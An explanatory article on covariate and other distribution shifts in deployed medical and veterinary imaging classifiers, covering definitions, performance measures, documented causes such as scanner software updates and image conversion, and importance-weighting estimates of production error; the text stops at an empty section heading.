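# Covariate shift in deployed medical-imaging classifiers: how it is detected and what it does to performance

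## Deployed image classifiers and the kinds of distribution shift

A medical-imaging classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each finding it covers, such as pneumonia or a suspicious mass. Its developers train it on images for which they already have the answer, test it on more images of the same kind, and release it to hospitals or veterinary clinics. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by December 2024, 777 of them in radiology.

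A classifier often stays unchanged after release while the images it receives change. Hospitals replace scanners, manufacturers update the software that turns raw signals into images, new groups of patients arrive, and radiologists revise what they count as a finding. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the probability of each finding, given the image, stays the same. It is hard to tell whether a particular change is a covariate shift.

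### Scores, thresholds and measures of performance

To turn a score into a decision, the developers choose an operating threshold before release, and the classifier reports the finding whenever the score reaches it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice should follow from the medical harms of false positives and false negatives. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

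The usual measures are easiest to understand with a small example. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores ten chest X-rays. The four with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six without score 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the classifier flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it leaves unflagged, here five of six, or 83%. Both depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the one false positive but lowers sensitivity to two of four.

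The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The ten X-rays make 24 such pairs, and the image with the finding scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.92. A classifier that guessed would get 0.5.

Calibration is the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. The ten scores add up to 4.0, and four of the images show pneumonia. The agreement also holds within parts of the range. For example, the four highest scores average 0.75, and three of those four images show pneumonia. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, counted as 1 if the image shows pneumonia and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. It is 0.13 here, compared with 0.24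 for a classifier that gave every image a score of 0.4.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, which matters a good deal for monitoring. If every score in the example were halved, the order of the images would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.92. But the scores would imply two cases of pneumonia when there are four, and sensitivity would be zero because no score would reach 0.5. Real models show milder versions of this. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied. At the 10% threshold, the model caught 414 of the 434 cancers and also flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours.

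### Three ways for the data to change

Let X stand for an image and Y for the finding, 1 if present and 0 if absent. The developers' images and findings are draws from a joint distribution P_dev(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of image and finding. Those that come after release are draws from P_prod(X,Y), in the notation that Fitzke, Stack and colleagues (2021), in *RapidRead*, use for a veterinary X-ray system. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

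P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In the split on the left, P(X) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the finding given the image, which is the quantity a classifier tries to estimate. In the split on the right, P(Y) is the prevalence of the finding, and P(X|Y) describes what images with and without it look like. The definitions of the shifts come from asking which factor moves:

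- Covariate shift: P_dev(X) ≠ P_prod(X), while P_dev(Y|X) = P_prod(Y|X).
- Prevalence shift, also called label shift: P_dev(Y) ≠ P_prod(Y), while P_dev(X|Y) = P_prod(X|Y).
- Concept shift: P_dev(Y|X) ≠ P_prod(Y|X).

A hospital that begins to X-ray many more elderly patients has a covariate shift, provided that a given image indicates the same chance of pneumonia as before. Prevalence shift occurs when, for example, pneumonia becomes more common one winter but looks the same on X-rays. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) simulates this by resampling a Spanish collection of chest X-rays until the share with pneumonia rises from 4% to 20%. Concept shift occurs when the same pattern on an image is given a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski,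 Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives the example of radiologists who, after 2020, might label certain patchy opacities in the lungs as COVID-19 pneumonia when they would earlier have labelled them as bacterial pneumonia.

A change in prevalence alone can change both P(X) and P(Y|X), so the kinds of shift are less separate than their definitions suggest. Suppose a hazy pattern appears in half of all X-rays with pneumonia and in 5% of those without. At a prevalence of 4%, 1,000 X-rays include 20 with both the pattern and pneumonia, and 48 with the pattern but no pneumonia, so the probability of pneumonia given the pattern is 29%. At a prevalence of 20%, the counts are 100 and 40, and the probability is 71%. Pneumonia looks the same in both cases, but P(Y|X) has more than doubled for that pattern. P(X) has also changed, because the pattern now appears in 14% of images instead of 7%.

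Taken literally, the definition of concept shift also covers prevalence shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this overlap by requiring P(X) to stay the same in a concept shift. This requirement is narrow, because a hospital can change its diagnostic criteria and its scanners in the same month. It is more practical to separate the two shifts by how the probabilities can be corrected. After a pure prevalence shift, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities from the old ones once someone knows the new prevalence. No such formula exists for a change in diagnostic criteria, and hospitals may have to label images again.

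Performance measures also respond differently. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on P(X|Y), so a pure prevalence shift does not change their expected values. Other measures change a lot, including the share of flagged images that show disease. With the sensitivity and specificity of the ten-image example, three of every four flagged images have pneumonia at a prevalence of 40%, but only about one in six at 4%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) makes the same point about accuracy and about decision rules tuned at the old prevalence, and recommends recalibration after such a shift.

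The source of the labels determines whether it is more natural to split the joint distribution P(X,Y) into P(X) and P(Y|X) or into P(Y) and P(X|Y). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A dermatologist's judgement of "suspicious" would change with the image, so the image causes the label, and P(X) can reasonably vary while P(Y|X) stays the same. A laboratory's diagnosis from biopsied tissue would not change. In that case the disease causes the appearance, so it is more natural for P(Y) to vary while P(X|Y) stays stable. Labels taken from radiology reports fall between these cases, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

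A new scanner is the most commonly mentioned case and the hardest to classify. Roschewitz and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both treat acquisition shift, a change in how images are made, as a form of covariate shift because it directly affects the image's appearance. That is correct only if P(Y|X) stays the same, which it may not. For example, if a software update brightens every chest X-ray, a degree of whiteness at the base of the lung that used to indicate fluid will also occur in healthy patients, so the probability of fluid given that image falls. Castro and colleagues add a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. They define acquisition shift as a change in P(X|Z), the way anatomy turns into pixels, and list it separately from population shift, which they match with covariate shift. Calling a scanner change a covariate shift therefore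 assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, and this assumption should be checked.

### Loose and rival names

Outside the formal definitions, terms are used inconsistently, and "data drift", the most common, is also the least settled. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines it as a change in the distribution of the inputs, which would be P(X), but its examples include disease trends and differences between medical practices, which can alter P(Y) or P(Y|X). Dombrowski and colleagues found both a narrow sense in the literature, limited to the inputs, and a broad sense, which they adopted, that covers a change in any factor of the joint distribution.

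Papers also use the more specific names inconsistently. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of a working group at the UK's medicines regulator. It defines covariate drift as any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, so nearly every prevalence shift qualifies too. It also counts a change in the operating threshold as concept drift, although moving a threshold changes what the classifier reports and not the relation between images and disease. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitoring at two hospital trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives changes in disease prevalence as an example of covariate drift. Dolin and colleagues, whose formal definitions are careful, list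 a change in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift. Each way of classifying prevalence shift has some justification, because a change in prevalence changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), as the hazy pattern showed.

In the 2024 text of their paper, Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) preserved. But if P(Y|X) is constant, P(Y) can change only because P(X) has, so this definition describes a covariate shift. The conference version gives the standard condition, in which P(X|Y) is preserved. The 2024 definition looks like a slip in notation, because the method in both versions adjusts prevalence by resampling images according to their labels, which fits the standard condition.

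Distinguishing the kinds of shift matters because their remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for prevalence shift can badly damage calibration if the cause is covariate shift. Readers who see "we detected drift" in a paper or a vendor's document should check which factor was measured.

### Why monitoring starts without labels

The direct way to check whether a classifier still works is to compute its sensitivity and calibration on recent cases. This requires labels, which images in production don't have when they arrive. A biopsy result may take days or weeks, and many patients never get one because doctors don't take a biopsy when the scan looks normal. Castro and colleagues describe this selection effect in dermatology, where doctors refer a patient for biopsy only if the lesion already looks suspicious, so the lesions with a confirmed diagnosis do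 not represent lesions in general. A cancer that both the doctor and the classifier missed is among the cases least likely to get a label soon.

Experts can label images specifically for monitoring, but this takes considerable work. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes current monitoring in radiology as retrospective and dependent on laborious annotation by radiologists. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe, who gave a similar account. The most common method was to retrospectively compare the AI's results with the written reports by hand, and the lack of time and staff was one of the biggest obstacles. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's at all.

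Radiology reports can supply labels for checking a classifier, particularly now that language models can read them in bulk, but the reports can omit findings. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that extracts diagnoses from de-identified reports, compares them with the classifier's output across several facilities, and passes the disagreements to people for review. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compares report-derived labels for an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, with the judgement of experts who looked at the images. Agreement was close to zero, mostly because the reports left out the finding rather than denied it. A radiologist may well not mention an enlarged heart when it has been large for years and the X-ray was taken for another reason.

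Once a classifier is part of the clinic's routine, its advice can change the treatment and so the outcome that would have served as the label. Withholding the advice for a comparison group of patients would help, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes the ethical and regulatory obstacles. The advice can also influence the radiologist's judgment. Over ten reading sessions in three months, Luis and colleagues asked readers at the two NHS trusts to accept or reject the output of commercial chest X-ray classifiers. The rate of agreement was stable at one trust but rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine. With four readers at each trust, this evidence is suggestive at most. But if readers do start to adopt the classifier's answers, labels from their reports will overstate its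 accuracy.

Images are all available immediately and at no extra cost, which is why so much monitoring begins with their distribution, P(X). But unlabelled images alone cannot reveal a concept shift, which is a change in P(Y|X).

### The vocabulary of testing

Monitoring without labels compares two sets of images. The reference set usually comes from validation, where the classifier's performance is known. The monitoring window is a batch of recent production images, such as the last 500 or all those from the last week.

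Comparing raw pixels is rarely useful because an X-ray has so many, and even two exposures of the same patient differ in almost all of them. Many methods therefore pass each image through a neural network and compare embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to summarise each image. Roschewitz and colleagues compress these further, to 32 numbers per image. The choice of network matters because a test on embeddings cannot detect a change that the embeddings leave out.

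A two-sample test then measures the difference between the two collections. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both collections came from the same distribution. When the p-value falls below a preset limit, often 0.05, the system raises a drift alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of windows with no change that still trigger an alarm. With a limit of 0.05, it is about 5% per test, so a hospital that tests weekly could expect two or three false alarms a year even if the distribution of its images stayed the same.

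An alarm of this sort concerns only the images. Dolin and colleagues propose a separate performance test, which needs labels and checks whether a measure such as accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, the smallest drop that would matter clinically. The ordinary test on images has no such tolerance, so given enough images it will detect differences far too small to affect any patient.

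## How the images change after a model is released

RapidRead, the veterinary system that Fitzke and colleagues describe, is exposed to almost every kind of change at once. More than 3,500 hospitals and clinics have sent X-rays of dogs and cats to the company behind it, and the system processes over 15,000 images a day. Clinics differ in their equipment, how they position animals and the mix of breeds they see. If every clinic sent the same number of images, about four a day, a new detector at one clinic would affect about one image in 3,500.

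A change that is sudden for one clinic can be gradual for the whole network. If a few clinics replace their machines every week, the network's combined images change slowly and steadily, even though each clinic's images change overnight when its machines are replaced. The table gives the usual pattern for each cause, but real cases often differ.

| Cause | What changes in the image | Usual time course | Reach | Who usually knows first |
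|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner or detector | Noise, fine detail, contrast | Sudden | One device or site | The hospital or clinic that buys it |
| Manufacturer's software update | Brightness, contrast, edge sharpness | Sudden, on a different date for each machine | Eventually most machines of that model | The manufacturer, then the hospital's engineers |
| Compression, conversion or routing | Resolution, grey levels, missing or wrong images | Sudden | Every image that takes that route | IT staff if they planned it, otherwise often nobody |
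| Protocol and positioning | Angle, magnification, body part in view | Sudden for a new written protocol, gradual for habits | One site or team | The department for a protocol, often nobody for habits |
| Breed, species and size | Body proportions | Gradual, but sudden when new clinics join | One clinic or region | The company that signs up the clinics |
| Human patients | Anatomy and the mix of diseases | Gradual, but sudden in an epidemic or after a change in referrals | A site, a region or everywhere | Hospital managers for referrals |

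### Scanners and detectors

Detectors differ in how much noise they add, how fine a detail they resolve and how they convert radiation into shades of grey. Two machines can produce images of the same patient that look alike to a radiologist but have quite different pixel values.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared machines from three manufacturers in a Swiss breast-screening programme. A commercial classifier that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 gave median scores of 10 for Siemens, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. The women also differed, with radiologists rating the breasts as dense in 42% of the Siemens mammograms and 51% of the GE ones. A new site usually brings both a new machine and a new population, so a simple comparison of sites cannot separate their effects. When the researchers adjusted for density, age and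 medical history, the Philips scores were still about 10 points lower on average.

The Swiss sites also changed during the two-year study. One replaced its machine. The classifier could not process images from another site's machine until September 2023, so the researchers had to leave out all 4,256 of that site's examinations. In live use, fixing such a problem would add a whole site's images to the stream at once.

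Images can change when a clinic switches to a newer machine from the same manufacturer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied Google's mammography classifier in the NHS in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They found that images from the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions differed enough from those of the older Lorad Selenia to raise the share of women the classifier flagged. In their historical data, the older machine had imaged 77,840 women and the newer one only 4,692. The researchers then ran the classifier at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, about eight years after the mammograms they used to set its threshold were taken. They attribute the shift they found there partly to the newer machines, and also to a different mix of cases and a change in how the human readers worked.

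Handheld ultrasound probes are a harder case because they widen the range of image quality as well as shifting it. In *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, Kumar and Blaivas (2026) describe how image quality varies with the device, the operator's skill and the patient's build, even within one scan. The operator is often a bedside doctor with no specialist training in imaging. A ward can also buy a probe without involving the radiology department, so whoever monitors the classifier may learn of it only from the images.

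### Software inside the scanner

Scanner software processes the raw signals before anyone sees an image. It suppresses noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. In computed tomography (CT), it also applies a filter called a reconstruction kernel. A sharp kernel brings out the edges of bone but leaves more noise, while a smooth kernel reduces noise but blurs edges. An update that alters any of these steps changes every image the scanner produces afterward.

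The best-documented software update affected mammography units in the Scottish region of Grampian. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* covers five units of the same make and model, with no known differences when the study began. The share of women whom a commercial classifier flagged jumped on four of the units, at a different time on each. Using the image headers, the text fields that scanners store with each image, the researchers traced each jump to an update of the unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8 at the same time. The classifier had not changed, and the human readers did about as well after the update as before.

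The staggered dates make this good evidence, because a change in the women attending, or in how doctors referred them, would probably have affected all the units at about the same time. The study reports that the update included several enhancements that might affect the images, but it does not identify which pixels changed.

An ultrasound study compares old and new software more directly, because doctors measured the same breast masses with both. Shear wave elastography estimates how stiff a mass is from the speed at which a vibration travels through it, and the new software could display a wider range of speeds. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) report that the average speed in 385 patients rose from 3.0 metres per second with the old software to 4.9 with the new. The change is easy to see because their models took these speeds as numbers, but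 in a classifier that works on pixels it could be spread over thousands of values.

The AI developer has no control over such updates and may not hear of them. A hospital can postpone them for a while, but this is much less practical for a classifier that stays in use for years. For *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), de Vries, Lip and colleagues returned to Grampian for a seven-month study between February and October 2023, during which the hospital paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines. The classifier still flagged somewhat more women than in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that an update before the start may have been responsible, though chance could also explain the difference. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the classifier, but the team lacked the time and the approvals.

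*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* of digital pathology tools recommends full revalidation for a new scanner model but allows a more limited check for an upgrade within the same model. The Grampian update was nominally minor, which is a reason to check the classifier's outputs after minor upgrades too.

### Between the scanner and the classifier

An image usually passes through an archive, a format conversion and a resizing step before it reaches the classifier, and any of these can alter it.

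Most of RapidRead's archive consisted of JPEG files that the company had shrunk to a width of 1,024 pixels and compressed with some loss of detail. The newer clinical workflow starts from DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, shrinks them to a height of 512 pixels and saves them as PNG files, which lose no further detail. Most of the training images had therefore been processed differently from the images in current use. The effect was probably modest, because Fitzke and colleagues shrank all the images again, to between 224 and 456 pixels a side, and included some of the newer images in training.

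Conversion can also discard shades of grey. An 8-bit file holds 256 of them, while many X-ray detectors record 4,096 or more. In *WindowNet*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, the usual reduction in bit depth lowered the average AUC from 0.772 to 0.759. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reports that a classifier's performance fell when its developers exported the images as 8-bit PNG files and recovered when they switched to 16-bit files.

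Converting an image file can change it in ways people often cannot see. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, pathology slides looked the same after conversion and recompression, but a neural network could distinguish the two versions, apparently by their sharpness. Even detectable changes can be harmless, however. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, a pilot study at one institution, reports that moderate compression of lung cancer slides changed a model's accuracy by less than 2%.

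How a scan is exported can matter more than how much it is compressed. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) exported one eye scan in three ways and passed each file to a model that outlines the layers of the eye. The pixel differences were subtle, but the model outlined the layers correctly in one file, left gaps in the retina in another and missed a membrane in the third. They also report that upgrading a widely used image-management program from Heyex 1 to Heyex 2 changed the resolution and headers of exported scans. The IT staff who install such an upgrade know its date but may have no reason to connect it with a classifier.

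Routing faults send a classifier the wrong image or no image at all. A single CT examination can contain scout images, slices in several planes, and versions reconstructed with different kernels or taken at different stages after a contrast injection. According to *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, software usually relies on header fields to pick the right series, and these fields are often incomplete or ambiguous. At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, staff changed the description of one type of MRI series, and the weekly runs of an algorithm that depended on the old wording fell to zero. Cook, Klug and colleagues, who monitor 17 algorithms there, report in *State of the AI* (2026) that they noticed the drop in a weekly count and traced it by asking the MRI technologists. A second algorithm stopped receiving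 images after a change in the surrounding computer systems.

Before training the X-ray classifier RapidRead, Fitzke and colleagues used a neural network to remove images of irrelevant body parts. This and other filters removed about 31% of the nearly four million available images. In production, another network checks each X-ray's orientation and rotates it if necessary. If production lacked equivalent filters, the classifier would receive kinds of images that its developers had excluded from training.

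Images can go missing without noticeably changing the mix of those that arrive. In the 2023 Grampian study, an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the classifier. De Vries and colleagues compared the affected women with the others and found almost identical rates of cancer, 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000. The fault would have shown up in a count of the images received, but probably not in a statistical test on them.

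### Protocols and positioning

A protocol specifies which views to take and which settings to use. When a department rewrites its protocol, its images change on a known date. Staff habits change more slowly, as people come and go, and nobody records those changes.

A patient's position relative to the X-ray machine can by itself change how anatomy looks in the image. Portable machines usually take bedside chest X-rays from front to back, which places the heart farther from the detector and enlarges its shadow. If a hospital takes a larger share of its X-rays at the bedside, the average heart will look larger in its images even if patients' actual heart sizes have not changed.

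Positioning varies even more in veterinary work because animals cannot follow instructions to stand straight and hold their breath. Vets have measured some of the effects with the vertebral heart score. On a side view of the chest, the vet measures the length and width of the heart, lays both distances along the spine from the fourth thoracic vertebra, and adds up the number of vertebrae they cover. *Vertebral Heart Score and Vertebral Left Atrial Size as Radiographic Measurements* (Baisan and Vulpe, 2025), a review of this method, cites a study of 63 dogs whose scores averaged 9.8 when they lay on their right side and 9.5 when they lay on their left. Studies of Chihuahuas and Cavalier King Charles Spaniels found no significant difference between the sides. Scores are also 0.36 higher when the heart is full than when it has contracted, which is about as large as the difference between sides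 in the 63 dogs.

### Breed, species and size

The differences between breeds are much larger. Baisan and Vulpe list average scores for healthy dogs of many breeds. A guideline for a common heart valve disease sets 11.5 as the general cutoff for an enlarged heart. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many healthy dogs of each breed would exceed that cutoff if the breed's scores followed a bell curve.

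| Breed | Healthy dogs measured | Average score ± standard deviation | Estimated share at or above 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Shepherd | 20 | 9.7 ± 0.7 | Under 1% |
| Labrador Retriever | 25 | 10.8 ± 0.6 | 12% |
| Boxer | 20 | 11.6 ± 0.8 | 55% |
| French and English bulldogs | 30 | 12.7 ± 1.7 | 76% |

Most healthy bulldogs would be classed as having an enlarged heart by the general standard, so the guideline accepts a breed-adjusted cutoff instead. Part of the reason is that the score measures the heart against the vertebrae, whose size varies by breed. *The Differences in Radiographic Vertebral Size in Dogs* attributes variation in the scores to these differences.

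The samples are small, and studies of the same breed can disagree. Bagardi, Locatelli and colleagues (2021), in *Breed‐specific vertebral heart score, vertebral left atrial size*, cite a previously reported normal value of 10.6 for Cavalier King Charles Spaniels, while Baisan and Vulpe also list a group of 30 that averaged 10.1. Disagreements of half a vertebra do not change the main result, since bulldogs and German Shepherds differ by three vertebrae.

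A classifier applies no explicit cutoff of this kind, but it can learn something similar if its training images include few bulldogs. If bulldogs rise from 2% to 10% of the healthy dogs it is used on, bulldogs with a score of at least 11.5 rise from about 1.5% to 7.6% of all healthy dogs. Whether this shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged depends partly on whether the breed is recognisable in the image.

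Species and size can shift in the same way. RapidRead handles both dogs and cats, and the 100 dogs in the original study of the heart score weighed between 2 and 75 kilograms. Breeds usually gain and lose popularity over years, but the mix of animals can change within a week when a veterinary company signs up a chain of clinics in a new country, which its sales staff will know about before its data scientists do.

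### Human patients

A patient's age and sex affect breast and bone density and the shape of the chest. The average age of a hospital's patients usually changes slowly, but a new referral agreement can change the mix of patients in a day, for example when the hospital takes over emergency cases from a neighbour that has closed its emergency department.

Patients can also change while the rules for inviting them stay the same. Routine screening in Grampian found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women in 2023, compared with 8.0 in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that delays during the COVID-19 pandemic may have left some women waiting more than three years between screens, though the background rate of cancer may also have varied.

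A new disease can change the images from every scanner in a region at once. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues found that chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital changed abruptly in March 2020 and had not returned to their earlier pattern by mid-2021. Everyone knows the cause of a change like this, which is rarely the case when a software update alters the images.

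### Published cases with dates and labels

To study one of these changes properly, researchers need to know when it happened and which machines it affected, and they need reliable labels from before and after. Few published datasets have all three. Cook and colleagues found few, if any, articles on practical experience of monitoring radiology algorithms, and their own team began monitoring in earnest only in 2024. Cai and colleagues describe their work as one of the first studies of how updated imaging software affects AI.

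Hospitals often remove the dates from images in public collections to protect patients. PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, kept them, so Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) chose it for the drift experiments in *CheXstray*. But they note that the labelling method began to change in early 2014, from automatic reading of reports to manual labelling by radiologists. An apparent change in a classifier's performance at that point could come from the labels.

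Most of the best-documented examples of image change come from breast screening, where programmes examine many women in a standard way and follow them up. Even in large studies, positive cases accumulate slowly. In the London trial by Kelly and colleagues, screening found cancer in only 73 of 9,266 women. Veterinary evidence is thinner. Fitzke and colleagues name breeds, equipment and regional practice as likely causes of drift, but they do not describe a dated change in any of these at a particular clinic.

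## Why performance moves when only the images change

A classifier can make more mistakes after release if it receives more of the kinds of images it often gets wrong, even when neither the classifier nor P(Y|X) has changed.

### Performance as an average over images

Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays. In development, 95% of its images came from patients standing in the X-ray department, and it misclassified 8% of them. The other 5% came from portable machines at the bedside, and it misclassified 25% of those. Its overall error rate was 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 25% = 8.85%. If a hospital then uses it on 60% department and 40% bedside X-rays, the overall error rate rises to 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 25% = 14.8%, although the error rate on each kind of X-ray has not changed.

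The same reasoning works image by image. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for image x, and let the loss L(f(x), y) be the penalty for that output when the truth is y, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss on image x is

ℓ(x) = P(Y=1|x) L(f(x), 1) + P(Y=0|x) L(f(x), 0)

In a covariate shift nothing on the right-hand side changes, because the developers have frozen f and P(Y|X) stays the same by definition. If 30% of patients whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia, and the classifier does not report it, the classifier is wrong on 30% of such images, whichever hospital sends them. The average losses in development and production, R_dev and R_prod, therefore combine the same numbers in different proportions:

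R_dev = Σ p_dev(x) ℓ(x)

R_prod = Σ p_prod(x) ℓ(x)

Here p_dev(x) and p_prod(x) are the frequencies of image x before and after release. Performance gets worse if the images that become more common have above-average losses and improves if their losses are below average. With only 1% bedside X-rays, the error in the example would fall to 8.17%.

Performance can also stay level through a very large shift. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for features associated with a model's error. Only a shift in these features affects performance. A hospital could replace every X-ray machine without changing the error rate, provided the classifier is wrong equally often on images from the old and new machines.

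The two-group calculation assumes that the mix of images within each group stays the same. If the hospital starts taking bedside X-rays of much sicker patients, the 25% may change too.

### Reweighting the development images

Multiplying and dividing each term of R_prod by p_dev(x) turns it into an average over development images:

R_prod = Σ p_dev(x) w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = p_prod(x) / p_dev(x)

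A hospital can estimate the production error from labelled development images and unlabelled production images by weighting each development image by w(x). In the example, the weight is the image type's share of production images divided by its share of development images, which is 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for department X-rays and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for bedside X-rays. Among 1,000 labelled development images, the 950 department X-rays contribute 48 weighted errors and the 50 bedside X-rays contribute 100. The total is 148 weighted errors per 1,000 images, which is again 14.8%.

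This method is called importance weighting, and papers usually trace it to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which used the weights to fit models. In large samples, these weights are the best choice when the model is too simple to represent the true relation between inputs and outcome, because it cannot fit all inputs well and the weights favour those it will be used on. If the model can represent the relation, equal weights are best, since the same relation holds for every mix of inputs.

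Nobody can list the frequency of every possible X-ray, so the weights have to come from another model. Morrison and colleagues pool the two datasets and estimate, for each case, the probability p that it came from development. The weight is proportional to (1 − p)/p. If the pool has 1,000 images from each period, 50 of the development images and 400 of the production images are bedside X-rays, so p is 1/9 for a bedside X-ray and the weight is 8, as before.

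Reweighting makes the estimated error rate less precise. In the example, two-thirds of the weighted errors come from the 50 bedside X-rays, on which the classifier made only about a dozen mistakes. The usual summary of this imprecision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 279 for the 1,000 development images. That figure overstates the precision here. With 279 labelled production images, the standard error of the estimated error rate would be 2.1 percentage points, but for the reweighted estimate it is about 2.6. The formula depends only on the weights, so it does not account for the more variable losses on the heavily weighted bedside X-rays.

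The effective sample size shrinks quickly as more features shift. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that, in large samples, adding features can never increase it. As a rough example, suppose an embedding has 32 independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each shifts by a third of its standard deviation. A shift in one feature would leave about 90% of the sample effective, but shifts in all 32 would leave only about 3%, or some 30 images out of 1,000. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. This helps only if the remaining features still capture what affects the error, because otherwise the weights correct for the wrong shift.

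Another option is to make the weights more even by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a smaller power reduces variance but corrects less of the shift, and that the best power depends on things the user does not know, such as how severe the shift is. Taking square roots of the weights in the example raises the effective sample size to about 800 but lowers the estimated error to 10.7%, while the true error is 14.8%.

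Morrison and colleagues applied weighting to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years from non-image data such as age and smoking history. The labelled data came from a US screening trial, whose participants were more educated and less ethnically diverse than the wider population eligible for screening. A national survey supplied the characteristics of 189 eligible people. The weighted estimate of the Brier score was 0.052, with a standard error of 0.0075, which indicated substantially worse performance than the unweighted estimate did. Two other estimators, which model the expected loss directly, both gave 0.049. Nobody could check these figures because the survey data did not include later diagnoses, so the researchers split the trial data artificially into two populations with known outcomes. In that test, all three corrected estimates came close to the true values.

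The identity applies directly to measures that average over single images, such as the error rate and the Brier score. Sensitivity averages only over images with the finding, and AUC compares pairs of images, so both need extra steps. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimators for both under covariate shift and tests them in simulations.

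### Images with no development counterpart

The weight w(x) has p_dev(x) in its denominator, so it is undefined for images that never occurred in development. Morrison and colleagues therefore require that every kind of case in the target population could also have appeared in the source data. If 10% of production images come from a new type of handheld device, and the error on the rest is still 8.85%, the overall error could be between 8.0% and 18.0%. The only direct way to narrow that range is to use labelled images from the device.

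Images that were very rare in development cause nearly as much trouble as images that were absent. The density ratio, which serves as an image's weight, can grow without limit as p_dev(x) approaches zero, a case that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses. Suppose one kind of image rises from 0.1% to 10% of the total, giving it a weight of 100. A sample of 1,000 development images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every image in that sample would then have a weight of 0.90, and the effective sample size would be 1,000, which would not reveal the problem. The average weight would still be a clue, because it should be about 1 and would instead be 0.90.

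### Thin training data

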